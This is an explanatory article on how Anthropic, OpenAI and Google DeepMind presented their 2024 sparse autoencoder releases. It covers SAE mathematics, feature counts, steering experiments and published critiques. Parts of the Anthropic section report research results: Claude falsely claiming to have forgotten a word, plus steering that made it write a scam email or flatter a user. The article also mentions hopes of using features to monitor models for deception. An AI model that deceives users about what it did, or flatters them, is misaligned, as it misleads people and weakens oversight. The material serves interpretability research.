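# How OpenAI and Google DeepMind presented their sparse autoencoder releases in 2024

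## What a sparse autoencoder is and what was released in 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person might be able to interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models. Then, within about ten weeks, three AI companies announced SAEs for larger ones: Anthropic for Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind for its openly downloadable Gemma 2 models. All three reported finding millions of "features". To judge these counts, a reader needs some idea of what a feature is and how researchers count them.

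### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds its own result to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the residual stream holds 768 numbers for each token.

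The layers contain neurons, units that each output a single number. Some neurons stand for one thing, but quite often a neuron stands for several, which makes interpretation harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

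The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model with 768 numbers per token could represent only 768 concepts if each number had one meaning. It can represent far more if each concept has its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of all 768 numbers, and the directions need only be nearly at right angles to one another. Concepts that are present at the same time then interfere with one another, but the interference stays low because few are present at once. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the example that relativity matters to a question about Einstein and eggs matter to a text about omelettes, but relativity probably doesn't matter to the text about omelettes. Superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) called it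 a "hypothesised cause" of polysemantic neurons, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the same phrase.

Neurons can also take on several meanings for reasons unrelated to superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Partly for this reason, the team stopped trying to design models whose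 neurons each have one meaning and began decomposing the activations of existing models.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes a vector of activations, x, and computes an activity for each of a very large number of units, the latents, leaving nearly all of them at zero. The decoder then rebuilds x from the few that remain. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's technical report, write the two steps as

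$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

In the first line, W_enc gives every latent a score, b_enc shifts the scores up or down, and σ turns the low ones into zeros. In the second, each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by that latent's activity, then sums the results and a constant, b_dec, to get the reconstruction, x̂.

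In an invented example, far smaller than any real SAE, the activations are 4 numbers and the SAE has 8 latents. Latents 1 to 4 each point along one of the four numbers. Latent 2, for example, has the direction (0, 1, 0, 0). Latent 5 has the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), and latents 6 to 8 each flip the signs of a different pair of its last three numbers. To score a latent, the encoder multiplies the activations by the latent's direction, number by number, adds up the products and subtracts 2. It then sets negative scores to zero. In this example, b_dec is zero.

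Suppose the activations are (2, 5, 2, 1). Latent 2 scores 5 − 2 = 3, and latent 5 scores (2 + 5 + 2 + 1)/2 − 2 = 3. The other six come out at zero or below. The encoder therefore outputs the code (0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0), with two of the eight latents active. The decoder computes 3 × (0, 1, 0, 0) + 3 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5). Every number is off by a half, so the squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If researchers had found that latent 2 is active on legal writing and latent 5 on French, they could read the original vector as French legal writing, plus a small remainder that the two latents don't capture.

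Nobody chooses the directions by hand in a real SAE. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over millions or billions of activation vectors:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activities weighted by λ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, explains that training needs both terms because without the first, the encoder could produce tidy codes that have lost the original activations, and without the second, it could use many small activities on every input. The next table applies the formula to three possible codes for (2, 5, 2, 1).

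| Active latents | Squared error | Sum of activities | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 and 5, at 3 each | 1 | 6 | 1.6 | 7 | 61 |
| 1 to 4, at 2, 5, 2 and 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

With λ at 0.1, the best of the three codes is a plain copy of the four original numbers, which is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. With λ at 10, the best option is to switch every latent off. With λ at 1, no setting of the eight latents gives a lower total than the two-latent code. But the formula does not determine which λ is right. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) concede that they do not know how to strike this balance, or how to tell whether they have struck it well.

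The penalty also makes the SAE produce activities that are too low, which researchers call shrinkage. Raising both activities in the example from 3 to 3⅓ would cut the squared error from 1 to ⅔, but at λ = 1 the penalty would rise by more than the error fell. Anthropic's SAEs had this problem because they combined the L1 penalty with the simplest σ, a ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k highest-scoring latents and zeroes the rest. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU rule gives each latent its own threshold, learned in training. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token, unlike under TopK.

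None of these rules removes the trade-off. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions in the activations. They also describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with a latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active latent at a time, but it would be uninteresting.

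Squared error also doesn't measure how much the missing part mattered to the language model. To test this, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one point with the reconstruction, and measure how much the loss rises. In the example, the later layers would receive (1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 5, 2, 1). Lieberum and colleagues found that the loss rose more when they spliced into the residual stream than when they spliced into the output of a single part of a layer, although the reconstructions were about equally accurate. They suspect this is because all later computation depends on the residual stream, while any one layer contributes only a small part of it.

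The same replacement makes steering possible. A researcher changes a latent's activity by hand, decodes the latents, and feeds the result back to the model. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a Google explainer for newcomers, demonstrates steering by turning up a latent for cats. In the example here, setting latent 5 to 9 would feed (4.5, 7.5, 4.5, 4.5) back to the model, and if the label "French" is right, the model's text should become more French.

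### Latents and features

Training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. The resulting label can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly on an automated test.

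A latent is different from a feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use "latent" for the learned component of the SAE and "feature" for a property of the language model that the component may capture. Lieberum and colleagues made the same distinction in 2024, noting that earlier work normally used "feature" for both. Anthropic's paper also calls the SAE's units "features".

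When an announcement reports that researchers "found N million features", N million is the size of the SAE, which the researchers chose before training. Anthropic's three SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, all powers of two. Those latents could capture far fewer than N million features of the model. Some latents are dead, meaning that they have stopped activating, as about 65% had in Anthropic's largest SAE. Others divide one concept among themselves. Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco latent in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as allocating a limited number of latents to wherever they reduce the error most, and one feature may take up many of them.

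The count can also miss features. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that reconstruction alone does not let an SAE reliably tell apart two features that always occur together in the training data. Small SAEs also miss some features that larger ones capture.

Researchers can't settle the matter by checking latents against a language model's real features, because nobody has a list of them. They can run that check only on toy models into which they have built the features themselves, as in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). Such a list may not even exist. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the similarity of features across different models as a sign that something real was behind them. Later work makes that sign harder to rely on. Suvorikova and colleagues cite a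 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs with identical training learn different features. Lieberum and colleagues hoped Gemma Scope would help with several open problems, including whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model.

### Papers, announcements and downloads

Each company presented its work in three forms. The paper is for other researchers and contains the methods, the measurements and most of the caveats. The announcement on the company's website is much shorter and is for general readers. The third form is material that outsiders can use, such as a web page for browsing latents or files to download.

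OpenAI's wording differs between its paper and its announcement. The paper describes a "16 million latent autoencoder", while the announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), reports 16 million features.

The third form determines how much an outsider can check. A browsing page shows the passages on which a latent is active. Anyone who has the SAE's weights, the language model and enough computing power can splice the SAE into the model, steer the model and measure the effects. Anthropic offered an interactive page for exploring its latents. OpenAI released code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, but only a viewer for GPT-4. Google DeepMind released the weights of its SAEs, for language models that could also be downloaded, and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

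The releases came in this order:

- **21 May 2024:** Anthropic announced SAEs with up to 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **6 June 2024:** OpenAI announced an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4.
- **31 July 2024:** Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.
- **August 2024:** The technical report on Gemma Scope by Lieberum and colleagues appeared as a preprint.

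## Anthropic's announcement of May 2024

Anthropic published first, on 21 May 2024, with the post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. In it, Anthropic reported "a significant advance in understanding the inner workings of AI models" and said it had identified how Claude Sonnet represents millions of concepts. It twice called this the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model".

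Anthropic's claim to be first depends heavily on the qualifier "production-grade". In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that other groups had already tried similar techniques on models somewhat larger than the very small one it had studied in 2023. Templeton and colleagues also cite earlier work that found meaningful directions in models' activations without SAEs, for example with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations. The work was new in its scale and in studying the exact model that customers were using. Outsiders couldn't judge how big a step it was because the team withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competitive reasons.

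"Millions of concepts" is harder to defend, because it treats every latent as a concept. The largest SAE had about 12 million working latents, but nobody had looked at more than a tiny fraction of them. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, explain each one and then predict its activity on new text. The predictions were significantly more accurate for latents on average. The team also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. Random sampling rules out picking only the nicest examples, so this is good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. But it does not show how many of the 12 million latents stand for a concept.

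The post describes the model in psychological terms, referring to what it is "thinking" (Anthropic's quotation marks), to a "conceptual map", and to the model's ability to "understand and wield" concepts. Some of this rests on a measurement of how close the latents' directions are to one another. Anthropic found latents for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the film *Vertigo* near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and latents for relationship breakups and the phrase "catch-22" near one for inner conflict. It concluded that the model's organisation of concepts matches human ideas of similarity "at least somewhat", which seems fair. It also suggested that this might explain Claude's talent for analogies, but that is a guess, since measuring distances between directions doesn't show how Claude makes an analogy.

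Anthropic could have gone further in this direction, but its post leaves out the results of asking Claude questions such as "How do you feel?" Templeton and colleagues found that these questions activated latents for ghosts, entrapment and AI becoming self-aware. They warned that this doesn't imply that Claude has such qualities. The model might, for instance, use a latent for emotions to deny having any.

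### What the steering experiments show

The post's main argument rests on steering experiments. Asked about its physical form, Claude usually answers that it has none, but when the researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent, it answered that it was the bridge. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when they turned up a scam-email latent. When a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally points out that the saying is old, but with a latent for sycophantic praise turned up, it called the user an unmatched genius. Anthropic concluded that features shape the model's behaviour as well as correlating with its input, and that they are "likely to be a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world".

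How much this proves depends on the details of the method. Templeton and colleagues split the activations x into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. They changed one latent's activity in the reconstruction from its actual value, f_i(x), to a chosen value, c, and then added the error back. Because the decoder only adds up directions, everything except the changed latent cancels out, and the later layers receive

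$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

where d_i is the latent's direction. In the French legal writing example from the previous section, raising latent 5 from 3 to 9 gave a reconstruction of (4.5, 7.5, 4.5, 4.5). Adding back the error, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), gives (5, 8, 5, 4), which is the original vector plus 3 in each position. So a steering experiment tests one direction. It would come out the same if every other latent in the SAE were meaningless.

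The evidence is fairly strong for the latents the researchers tested, because the test could easily have failed. They had labelled each latent from text where it was active. They then turned it on in text where it was inactive, and the effect was what the label had led them to expect.

However, Templeton and colleagues set the bridge and scam-email latents to ten times the highest activity seen on the SAE's training data, and the praise latent to five times. They report that interesting results typically required values outside the observed range, while values around a hundred times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that a latent normally works alongside several related ones, so a single latent has to be set higher to have the same effect. That may well be right, but the experiments still show how Claude behaves in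 a state that ordinary text may never produce. In the post, Anthropic gave no figures for these settings. It described the scam-email latent as activated "sufficiently strongly" and the praise latent as set to "a high value".

The scam-email latent is active when Claude reads a scam email, and Anthropic presumed that it helps Claude recognise such emails and warn the user. Using the latent to steer Claude into writing a scam email doesn't test that. A better test would be to switch the latent off while Claude reads a scam email and see whether the warning disappears.

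Templeton and colleagues ran tests of this kind on other latents, which support the claim about faithfulness better than anything in the post. They gave the model the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and set each active latent to zero in turn, measuring how much the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" changed. The two latents with the largest effect were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. When they repeated the test with a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the top five latents were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as they should.

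These experiments never push a latent beyond its normal range. But there are only a few of them, and the team called the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps, perhaps because the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

They also showed that a list of a model's most active latents is a poor guide to its reasoning. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the Bryant prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Across the examples the team analysed in full, the correlation between a latent's activity and the effect of removing it was 0.12. Attribution, a quick estimate of how much the output would change without the latent, was a better guide, with a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect.

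Even a successful removal doesn't show that the model itself uses the same units as the SAE. The one San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE and several of the eleven in the largest would presumably all steer Claude towards the city, so we can't tell from steering alone which SAE, if either, divides the subject as the model does. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a version of this problem might mislead them, since some results about AI or dishonesty could change if the SAE grouped the fine-grained concepts differently. They add that a latent's effects might differ from what its activity suggests, but they had seen no evidence of either problem.

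### The caveats in the post and in the paper

Anthropic qualified its examples once, noting that the sycophancy latent shows only that Claude could flatter people, not that it will. The main caveats come in the last paragraph before the link to the paper and contain no figures. The table compares them with what the researchers wrote in the paper.

| Subject | Post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The features are a small subset of the concepts the model learned | Probably orders of magnitude short of all the features |
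| Cost | A full set would take vastly more compute than training the model did | Much more compute than training, so the field needs more efficient algorithms |
| Circuits, meaning how features work together to produce an output | Still to be found | Still to be found, with specific obstacles in the attention layers and in interference between weights |
| Safety | Researchers still need to show that the features can improve safety | Many features are "plausibly" useful, none shown to be "actually" useful |
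| Features spread over several layers | No mention | A fundamental problem that studying the residual stream only partly avoids |
| Measuring success | No mention | Unclear whether the training objective captures what researchers care about |

The post covers the first four subjects roughly as the paper does, but in less detail. The paper's extra detail is useful on coverage. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude could name every London borough, yet they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. They also found that whether a concept gets its own latent depends closely on how often it appears in the training data. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working latents.

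The omission in the last row is the serious one. The caveats in the final paragraph all describe remaining work, so a reader would conclude that the method works and needs extending. Templeton and colleagues were less sure of the method. They could predict how the training loss would fall as they used more compute, but wrote that it was unclear whether such results were "really getting at the fundamental thing we care about".

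This uncertainty also applies to the uses the post hoped for. Anthropic suggested that the techniques might be used to monitor AI systems for deception, steer them away from bias, or remove dangerous subject matter. It also suggested a "test set for safety" to find problems that remain after ordinary training has removed all the visible ones. The closest thing to a trial is an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. The inner-conflict latent was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

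It's a neat result, but the researchers already knew that Claude's answer was false. A monitor would have to catch falsehoods that nobody had noticed, which requires a latent that is active nearly every time the behaviour occurs. Templeton and colleagues said they had found this consistency harder to measure than whether a latent's label fits the text that activates it. Their basic check was that the bridge latent responded strongly to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but a famous bridge is a much easier case than deception.

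### The demonstration, the memo and the information sheet

For 24 hours later that week, visitors to Anthropic's website could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Sonnet steered by turning up the bridge latent. Anthropic said that if asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic said it wanted people to see the impact its interpretability work could have.

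Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to play a part or trained it on new data, and called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That describes the intervention accurately, since the researchers changed activity along one direction, but the effect was broad. The bridge came up in reply to most questions, relevant or not, and Anthropic warned users that the model might behave in jarring ways. Still, the demonstration was better evidence than a handful of printed replies, because anyone could choose the questions, though not the latent.

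Anthropic also had policymakers in mind. Its post links to a policy memo with the same title, and the researchers thank the company's policy team in the paper's acknowledgements for helping them write a "policy 2-pager".

A third document, Anthropic's undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding*, is for businesses. It presents interpretability under the headings "Enhanced Control", "Improved Safety" and "Regulatory Readiness". Anthropic wrote that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model came to produce a particular output, which would matter in heavily regulated industries such as financial services. If "promise" means more than "might one day provide", this is the most ambitious claim in the 2024 material on Sonnet. An audit trail would have to trace an output back through the model's computation, which requires finding the circuits that Anthropic said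 in its own post were still unknown. The single-layer experiments on John and Kobe Bryant are small steps in that direction.

The sheet does include cautions. It opens by stating that nobody understands how large language models work, and later says that there is "a lot to do" before the techniques are practical. It even understates the results at one point, saying that researchers might be able to manipulate features "in future", a page or so before it describes Golden Gate Claude. But it exaggerates the work's originality by crediting Anthropic's team with having "pioneered" the use of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to study AI models. Templeton and colleagues gave more credit to earlier work, citing among others a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues that had already applied dictionary learning to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

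### Stephen Casper's critique

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper responded in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day the paper came out. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but wrote that it had fallen short of expectations. He also worried that Anthropic's interpretability work might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work.

Casper had put those expectations in writing on 5 May, as ten predictions with probabilities, and judged that Anthropic had fulfilled three. A prediction with probability p scored 1 − p if it came true and −p if it didn't, and the total was −0.74. This equals the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of the probabilities, so Casper had expected about 3.7 successes and got 3, which is a mild disappointment. Every prediction rated above 50% came true, and none rated below 50% did.

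Casper's stronger complaint was that Anthropic had shown attractive examples without showing that SAEs beat existing ways of changing a model's behaviour. A commenter asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper answered that a proper test would involve choosing the changes in advance and comparing SAEs with other methods of making them, whereas Anthropic had started with whatever features its SAEs happened to contain.

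The paper includes one such comparison, in an appendix. For each of seven cases, Templeton and colleagues built an alternative steering direction by subtracting the average activations on one or two counterexamples from those on one or two examples of the concept. The alternative worked about as well as the latent in two cases, and only the latent worked in the other five. But the team had chosen cases in which steering with the latent was already known to succeed, so the comparison could not reveal any in which only the alternative worked. The alternative method also used very little data. The researchers acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, and left a rigorous comparison to future work. They said they were steering to check what the latents do, rather than to find the best way to steer.

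Casper and the researchers hardly disagree about the facts. Both held that usefulness for safety was still unproven, and the researchers said so in nearly those words. They differ over how prominently to announce results of this kind. Some commenters thought Casper was too harsh on this point. One argued that finding out whether SAEs work on large models is important in itself, and that independent researchers can't run that experiment, whereas they can run some of the others. This seems right, and it is the best defence of the paper, but it is a weaker defence of the information sheet.

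Casper also suspected that Anthropic's publicity had already misled policymakers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Commenters blamed the firm, noting that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that the problem was far from solved. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed a letter to President Biden containing the same claim, later admitted that it was false. The May 2024 paper can't have prompted the claim, which predates it. One participant in the discussion accepted that Anthropic had been open about the remaining work, but still thought that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", the first of the paper's key results, encourage the misunderstanding.

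### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's later descriptions are plainer about how much remains unknown. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) begins by saying that the company doesn't understand how its models do most of the things they do.

A version of the paper with a new abstract appeared on a preprint server in May 2026. The team began the original, which had no abstract, by expressing pleasure at extracting "high-quality features" from Sonnet. Their opening cautions were about safety. They wrote that the work was very preliminary and that a model with a feature for lying does not necessarily lie. In the new abstract, Templeton and colleagues still report that SAEs can extract interpretable features from a production-scale model, and that steering with those features works as expected. But they end by acknowledging that they have not found all the features and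 have no rigorous way to check whether those they did find "faithfully capture model computations".

The second of these is directly relevant to the 2024 post, in which Anthropic called the features "likely to be a faithful part" of how Claude represents the world. The researchers also raised the problem of evaluation in 2024, but near the end of a very long paper.

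## OpenAI's announcement of June 2024

OpenAI published *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* on 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's post. Anthropic had begun by announcing an advance, but OpenAI began by admitting that it did not yet know how to interpret what goes on inside language models. It called the 16 million patterns it had found in GPT-4 "oft-interpretable" and defined features as patterns of activity "that we hope are human interpretable".

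That definition makes the headline number hard to dispute, because every latent is a pattern that researchers hope to interpret, no matter how few they can interpret. But the post's title refers to "concepts", and a reader who misses the word "hope" will probably think that OpenAI found 16 million concepts.

OpenAI then explained why features would be useful. Engineers can judge a car's safety from the specifications of its parts. They can't do the same for a neural network because people design only the algorithm that trains it, not its parts. SAEs are meant to identify those parts. OpenAI went further than its evidence when it wrote that an SAE identifies a handful of features "important to producing any given output". Training only pushes an SAE to reconstruct the activations, and Anthropic's researchers had just found that a latent's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the output.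 OpenAI's own list of limitations also partly contradicts its claim that the features "naturally align with concepts easy for humans to understand".

OpenAI's main claim in the post is that its methods scale better than earlier ones. It says past work "has not been shown to scale well", whereas its own methods reach "tens of millions of features on frontier AI models". The remark about past work is odd, since Anthropic had just announced an SAE with 34 million latents, and the post never mentions Anthropic. Gao and colleagues do discuss that SAE in their paper as an example of how many latents can die in training, which may be what OpenAI had in mind. "Tens of millions" is also generous, because the largest SAE in the paper has 16 million latents.

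To show what an interpretable feature looks like, OpenAI printed passages that activate particular latents. It labelled one latent "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". The passages for it include a programmer's remark that every real system has warts and a complaint about the corruption of churches. But another passage describes human vision as perfect, without "the slightest blurring". The latent may be about perfection as well as flaws, but five short passages aren't enough to tell. OpenAI went on to acknowledge this difficulty.

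### The Limitations section

OpenAI gave just over a fifth of the post to a section headed "Limitations", where Anthropic had made do with a paragraph.

OpenAI wrote that many of the features are still difficult to interpret. Many are active with no clear pattern, and others are sometimes active on text unrelated to the concept they usually seem to represent. It added that "we don't have good ways to check the validity of interpretations". The second problem is more serious because it also affects the features that do look interpretable. Someone who sees a common theme in a few passages has only a guess about what the feature represents, and OpenAI said it had no good way to test such guesses. Anthropic's post had not expressed this kind of doubt.

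Another limitation is that the SAE captures only part of what GPT-4 represents. OpenAI reported that when GPT-4 runs on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations, it performs as if it had been trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take "billions or trillions of features", and even one billion would be about 60 times as many as this SAE has. OpenAI didn't explain in the post how it reached this estimate, but the estimate fits with the view of Anthropic's researchers that they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet contains.

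OpenAI said that an SAE finds features at only one point in the model. Researchers would still need to learn how the model computes those features and how later layers use them. Gao and colleagues placed the GPT-4 SAE five-sixths of the way through the network because they expected a layer near the end to hold many features without being too specialised in predicting the next token. Most of the model's processing happens before that point, so a latent there might show that GPT-4 represents a concept without showing how it computed that representation.

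Gao and colleagues discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one of them acknowledged this problem. The researcher wrote that SAEs on the residual stream are "not exactly the right thing for finding circuits", and that SAEs might also fail to capture some kinds of information efficiently, such as features arranged in a circle. The researcher hoped the paper would provide a recipe for training SAEs quickly, so that "we bump into the limitations faster".

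The post ends by saying that OpenAI hoped the features would help to monitor and steer language models in the short term, and that it planned to test this on its frontier models. In the long term, it hoped interpretability would give "strong assurances" about the behaviour of powerful AI. The paper offers little evidence for either hope. Gao and colleagues report a steering experiment on GPT-2 small, in which pushing a profanity latent below zero made the model swear much less, although it still sometimes copied profanity from the prompt. They report no steering of GPT-4, so Anthropic had shown considerably more about steering.

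### TopK and the purpose of the GPT-4 autoencoder

The paper is mainly about how to train large SAEs. Gao and colleagues write in the abstract that they trained the GPT-4 SAE "to demonstrate the scalability of our approach", whereas OpenAI presented the work to the public as a discovery about GPT-4.

The method is TopK, the rule that keeps only the k highest-scoring latents. The encoder first subtracts a learned constant, b_pre, from the activations, and the decoder adds it back at the end:

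$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{pre}$$

Training mainly minimizes the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². It does not penalize the latents' activities, because TopK already limits how many can be active. In the earlier example of French legal writing, TopK with k = 2 would let both latents rise from 3 to 3⅓, which the L1 penalty prevented.

TopK is also more convenient because researchers choose the number of active latents directly. With an L1 penalty, they have to try several values of λ and see how many latents end up active, which makes it hard to compare two SAEs fairly. However, one of the OpenAI researchers said on LessWrong that the team didn't know which k gives the most interpretable latents. The paper also lists as a limitation that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the text is at that point.

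### What "16 million" counts

Gao and colleagues, like Anthropic, counted a latent as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. Of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's SAE, 7% were dead, which left about 15 million alive. In Anthropic's largest SAE, only about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. OpenAI's SAE was therefore about half the size but had about a quarter more live latents.

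Two changes to training accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. First, the researchers started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, so that it initially responds to the pattern it will add to the reconstruction. Second, they added a training objective that trains the highest-scoring dead latents (typically 512) to predict the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Dead latents would otherwise receive no training signal and could not recover. The extra objective increased training compute by only about 10%. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in the team's tests on GPT-2 small.

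TopK probably contributed little to the low number of dead latents. In an appendix, the researchers note that the SAEs they trained with other rules for comparison also had few dead latents, sometimes fewer than the TopK SAEs.

The comparison with Anthropic is good evidence that OpenAI's training wasted fewer latents, but weak evidence that OpenAI found more concepts. The two SAEs were trained on different language models, and a latent counts as alive if it was active even once in the last 10 million tokens, whether or not it means anything. It also isn't clear that there is a correct number of latents to aim for. A later paper, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, challenges the idea that latents form a unique and complete list of basic features. The researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which showed that the smaller ones were incomplete.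 They also applied SAEs to the latents themselves, which showed that latents are not basic units.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI wrote in the post that its method shows "smooth and predictable scaling". This refers to formulas that predict an SAE's error from its size or from the compute spent on it. For SAEs on GPT-4 with n latents, of which k are active at a time, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

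Here L is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activations. The first term falls as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n, so adding latents can't reduce L below it.

With k at 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for an SAE with 131,072 latents and 0.30 when extended to 16.8 million. So 128 times as many latents would remove a little over a quarter of the error, and an unlimited number would still leave 0.20. This remaining error surprised the researchers, since an SAE of unlimited size can in principle reconstruct everything. They suspect that some of the activations are unstructured noise, but say they don't fully understand why the error remains.

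Scaling is therefore predictable, but the gains are slow. The team couldn't use the GPT-4 SAE to confirm the formula at that size, because it ran out of compute before it could train the SAE to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. It also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error, which makes the method harder to apply to GPT-4's successors.

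The evidence supports the claim of "better returns to scale than prior techniques" reasonably well when TopK is compared with ReLU SAEs of the kind Anthropic used. For the same number of active latents, TopK's error fell faster as the SAEs grew. The advantage is less clear over Gated SAEs, which Google DeepMind researchers had published that April. Gao and colleagues ranked TopK best overall but described the two as comparable on reconstruction at 32,768 latents. They were also less confident in some of their comparison runs on GPT-4 than in the equivalent runs on GPT-2 small, although the results agreed.

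*SAEBench* (2025), a later set of standard tests for SAEs, found that better scores on measures such as reconstruction do not reliably make an SAE more useful in practice. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse than others on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts. Gao and colleagues had already written in 2024 that reconstruction and sparsity were not the ultimate objective.

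### How interpretable the latents are

The researchers therefore proposed other measures of quality. Besides splicing the SAE into the model, they ran three kinds of test:

- **Known concepts.** They took 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or whether a person is an athlete, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Latents did better than individual numbers in the residual stream, for GPT-4 as well as GPT-2 small.
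- **Simple explanations.** They used an automatic method to describe each latent as a set of short word patterns, then checked the patterns against new text. For one latent, 97% of the pattern's predictions were right and it covered 56% of the latent's activity. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.
- **Narrow effects.** They removed latents from GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible predictions, against 60% for removing one number from the residual stream.

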